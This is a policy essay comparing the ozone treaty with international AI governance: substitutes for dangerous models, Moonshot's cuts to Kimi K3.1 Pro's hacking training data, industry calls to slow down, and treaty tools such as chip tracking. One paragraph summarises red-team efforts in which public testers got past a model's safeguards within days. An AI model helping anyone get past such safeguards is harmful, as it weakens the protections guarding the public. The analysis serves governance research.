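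The White House had taken a softer line before either alarm became public. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies agreed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A White House group formed in October has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

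Political attention can also produce weak rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. The Montreal Protocol's first limits were weak too, but it included a procedure for tightening them. A weak AI law without such a procedure could use up the political attention that stronger rules would need.

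In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
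- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principles contain no numerical limits or deadlines, so they resemble the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

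Burnham had announced in September that he would seek a global agreement, and he set out the four principles on 30 November, five days before the joint statement on cryptography. He said he was acting because AI might come to improve itself without human direction, a prospect he had discussed with the institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). This suggests that expert advice did more than any single alarm to bring about the compact.

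The alarms prompted some decisions, almost all of them about security. After the cryptographic findings, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the upgrade of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards are a voluntary control on AI. In late November attackers, apparently helped by AI, struck Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. His government also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

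## Whether AI has producers and substitutes like those of the CFC industry

Governments could phase out CFCs because a few companies made most of them and those companies learned to make substitutes. People who offer the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI often expect AI developers to do something similar.

### Advocates and critics of the comparison

The Center for Humane Technology is an American non-profit that campaigns on the harms of digital technology. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of its podcast Your Undivided Attention, co-founder Tristan Harris argued that the Montreal Protocol disproves the belief that nobody can slow the race to build AI. CFC producers had also faced rivals who would take their customers if they stopped alone. The guest, Susan Solomon, who had led the 1986 expedition to McMurdo, thinks governments acted on ozone because the problem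 was personal (people feared skin cancer), perceptible (anyone could see the measurements fall) and practical to solve.

The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven parties with two-thirds of world consumption to take effect. The Center for Humane Technology (2025) makes this precedent look harder to repeat than it was by wrongly stating, on its page for the episode, that all 198 UN member states signed the treaty in Montreal. It repeated the figure in a correction after Harris had said 190. The UN has 193 members, and 198 is the number of parties, including the European Union, that have since joined the Protocol. Solomon says in the episode that about 25 countries joined at first.

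Solomon was more cautious about AI than her hosts. She called it an "urban myth" that the chemical companies had substitutes ready, and said they gave up CFCs partly because the products did not earn them much. AI companies, she said, are thinking about the enormous sums they could earn, so the public would have to push harder. She doubted that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans had not given up spray cans, which they could replace with products such as roll-on deodorant, and AI has no obvious substitute of that kind.

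*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the move from CFCs to HFCs in support of its plan to concentrate the most advanced AI research in one international body and ban it elsewhere. But HFCs did the same job as CFCs, whereas the plan would withhold the most advanced systems from everyone outside the consortium. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a narrower parallel, based on harm to people who neither made nor bought a product, and gives data-centre emissions as its AI example. This parallel works better because cleaner electricity can replace dirtier electricity without changing the AI.

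Critics of treaty comparisons have mostly focused on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects their objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about the risks, and its progress is fast and uncertain. The objection about private companies is weak for the ozone treaty, which also regulated private manufacturers. The other objections apply. CFCs also had many uses, but they all did the same kind of harm, which scientists could measure in the air.

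Finke (2026) also objects, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, that AI is advancing faster than ozone depletion did. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments could sign the Vienna Convention without limits and add them later. Finke concludes that because AI progress is exponential, an AI agreement would need limits from the start, and negotiators should instead postpone deciding when to lift them.

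Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a policy will not transfer. The most important test of a comparison with the ozone treaty is whether anything could replace the dangerous product.

### What would count as a substitute

A substitute for a CFC had to do the same job without carrying chlorine into the stratosphere, which was possible because a refrigerant does not need chlorine to work. A substitute for a dangerous AI model would have to do the work customers pay for without the skill that criminals could misuse, or without the tendency to act against people's wishes. A design that removes one of these dangers may leave the other.

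Narrower systems are the simplest candidate for a substitute. A model that only reads X-rays cannot break into a bank. But a company that wants one system to write code, answer customers and check contracts would have to buy several narrow ones, and none could handle an unforeseen task. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Some tools that use AI to find security flaws are narrow by design. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find security flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

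Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", proposed in 2025, deals mainly with the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Bengio would train a system to explain what it observes and estimate how likely each explanation is, without giving it goals. It could answer scientific questions or judge whether another system's planned action was too risky. But many customers want agents that carry out tasks, which Bengio deliberately designed it not to do. It would also need separate protection against misuse, because an accurate answer about how to attack a computer would help an attacker.

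Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. In one plan that Finke describes, they would extract the algorithms from a model's weights and verify that these meet written safety requirements. Many developers consider this infeasible. Finke suggests that governments could relax limits on AI once systems proven safe offered a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. TEAP similarly asked, for each use of CFCs, whether an alternative did the job well enough.

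Developers can also keep a capable model and put safeguards around it. Finke cites a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers in ten test cases. Nobody succeeded in all ten, though testers often succeeded in some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked in all ten. The dangerous knowledge was still in the model, and the safeguards only made it harder to reach. If a developer publishes the model's weights, users can remove many such safeguards.

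### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a partial substitute

Developers who publish their weights have more reason to remove a dangerous skill during training. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for by 4 November. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

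Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. The test required models to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 per cent |
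| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they prevented only about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point rise in the score that would otherwise have occurred from one model to the next. Most of the new hacking ability probably came from better programming and reasoning, which customers want. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a separate coding test, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. There is no score for the unfiltered version to compare this with, so it does not show how much the cuts reduced the model's ordinary skill.

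HCFC-22 was also a partial substitute, but a much better one, because a tonne of it destroys about a twentieth as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-12 under the Protocol's weighting. A model's hacking score does not measure damage in that way, because a criminal who needs only one working attack may get as much from a model that solves 81 per cent of the tasks as from one that solves 90 per cent.

Whether K3.1 Pro counts as a safer product depends on which model it is compared with. It is less dangerous than the model Moonshot could have released, but it solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3, which it replaces. Moonshot's decision to withhold the stronger hacking ability also did not make that ability unavailable, because anyone could use DeepSeek's model instead. American spray-can makers had the same problem in 1978, when European producers kept selling CFCs.

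Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also train an open model further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot removed, whereas the buyer of a refrigerator cannot cheaply turn its HFC back into a CFC. The Moonshot case shows that a developer can reduce a particular skill and still have a competitive product, but not that removing training data can keep hacking ability from rising as models improve.

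### Who makes advanced AI and what they stand to lose

Solomon recalls that about a dozen companies worldwide made CFCs. A similar number appear to lead AI development, few enough for negotiators to meet with all of them together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI compete in the United States, and Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

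Anthropic and OpenAI have far more at stake than DuPont did, because they sell little except AI. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could hope to sell the same customers a more expensive replacement. The AI companies could sell safer models, but neither has a product that a government ban on current models would make profitable.

A limit on producers would also do less to control the supply of AI than it did for CFCs. When a factory stopped making CFCs, its customers eventually ran out. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can keep and copy the files indefinitely, and the developer can no longer monitor their use or update the safeguards.

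New producers can also catch up. Finke notes that better data and algorithms keep improving models even without more computing power, so a given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes how quickly this happens in hacking. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability. Closed models improved first, and by the summer of 2026 Irregular found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open models it had tested before.

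Governments also have a military reason to want the most capable AI systems. The American armed forces insisted on CFC-113 for cleaning electronics, but using more of it gave them no advantage over the Soviet Union. Hatz finds that scholars expect AI to bring significant strategic advantages. In one model that Hatz reviews, by Stafford and colleagues, races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and safety work can increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. A partly safer AI system could therefore speed up the race, which was not a concern with partly safer refrigerants.

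### The call to slow down and DuPont in 1986

The heads of the leading American AI companies have nevertheless said they want to slow down. In July 2026 senior employees of several companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing progress in favour of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

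Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. They argue that rivals break antitrust law, and give subscribers less for their money, when they agree to progress more slowly than competition would require (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had already asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

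The companies' position resembles DuPont's in September 1986. DuPont also supported common limits without naming a ceiling or a date, and did not want to act alone while its competitors carried on. The AI leaders went further by calling for slower progress, whereas DuPont opposed any cut in existing production.

But DuPont expected the American government to regulate CFCs with or without a treaty, so common rules would cost it less. In September, the AI companies did not expect such regulation. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy", and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. Several bills to regulate AI have since appeared, but none has become law.

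DuPont could also support a negotiation that governments had already begun, whereas the AI leaders were proposing to cooperate with each other, which is why they were sued. On the plaintiffs' own reasoning, a limit set by Congress or by treaty would be lawful. CFC producers did work together directly, but on testing whether substitutes were toxic. Joint safety tests of AI models would be closer to that work than an agreement on how fast to develop the models.

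People disagree about whether the companies mean what they say. The plaintiffs' lawyer called such agreements "self-serving", while Trump asked why the companies wanted rules that would bankrupt them. These suspicions are hard to reconcile. A company might welcome a slowdown because it expected to lose its lead or because it sincerely feared its own product. DuPont's motives were also mixed, and its support still helped the treaty. The more important difference from DuPont's case is that no government was threatening the AI companies with anything worse than the rules they supported.

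### Which treaty tools could carry over

Drafts of an AI treaty have existed for several years. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a longer draft with commentary. They suggest leaving details such as inspection procedures out of the agreement, as governments did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four of the ozone treaty's tools could be useful in such an agreement, but each would need something inspectors can count.

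| Tool | What the ozone treaty counts | What an AI treaty would have to count and verify |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Shipments of listed chemicals and of products containing them | AI chips sold, their location and owners, and who rents their computing power |
| Aid for poorer states | The extra cost of converting a factory | Computing power or model access supplied, and whether recipients keep to the rules |
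| Limits that change on review | Tonnes produced and consumed, weighted by damage to ozone | Computing power used in each large training run, and the abilities of the resulting model |
| Exit terms | Formal notice from a government | Formal notice, plus any new data centres in countries outside the treaty |

Trade restrictions would work best on chips, which customs officers can inspect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that major powers could start tracking the location of all AI chips early, and perhaps prohibit data centres in bunkers or submarines, to make secret projects harder. Software would be harder to restrict, because a program written by a prohibited model may look like any other.

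Existing chip controls also have a different purpose from the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. A country could escape the treaty's restrictions by joining the Protocol or following the same rules, whereas the United States restricts chip sales to China to preserve its lead. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a programme led by Chinese and British researchers, argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests officials also doubted how well the controls were working.

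Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal closer to the Montreal design. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict essential inputs to non-members. Critics warn that a club of rich countries could entrench global inequality. Much would depend on whether a country could gain admission by following the rules, even if joining helped it catch up.

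The Multilateral Fund answered a similar complaint by paying developing countries' extra costs. Most poorer countries have no advanced AI developer whose conversion a fund could pay for. They would be giving up the option of developing advanced AI later, and nobody has a good way to price that. Access to approved models and computing power might be a better offer than cash. Donors would then have to check that recipients did not use the computing power for prohibited training, and recipients would want assurance that nobody could cut off their access in a political dispute.

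Regular review would be harder for AI because what a limit on computing power allows would keep changing. A tonne of CFC-12 did as much damage in 1998 as in 1986, so a fixed limit on it kept allowing the same amount of damage. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a developer could use the permitted amount to do what would once have taken 32 times as much. Governments would have to halve the limit every year to hold abilities steady, and smaller limits would bring many more computers under inspection.

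Finke expects reviews to work in the other direction, with governments raising the limit as AI becomes safer. Deciding what counts as safer is difficult. An absence of serious incidents is fairly easy to verify, but it is weak evidence about more powerful models, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to verify. Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

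The Montreal Protocol's exit terms have worked well because no party has used them. They allow a party to withdraw after four years by giving a year's notice. Security treaties have a less reassuring record. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

Finke proposes only four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI treaty, because builders have completed an advanced data centre in about that time. A longer period could leave members bound while a country outside the treaty overtook them. But a short period would let a member prepare in secret and leave just before a large training run. Ozone negotiators could accept a slower procedure, since a year of extra CFC production by one country would have done limited damage. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the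 treaty had a realistic chance of developing the most advanced AI.
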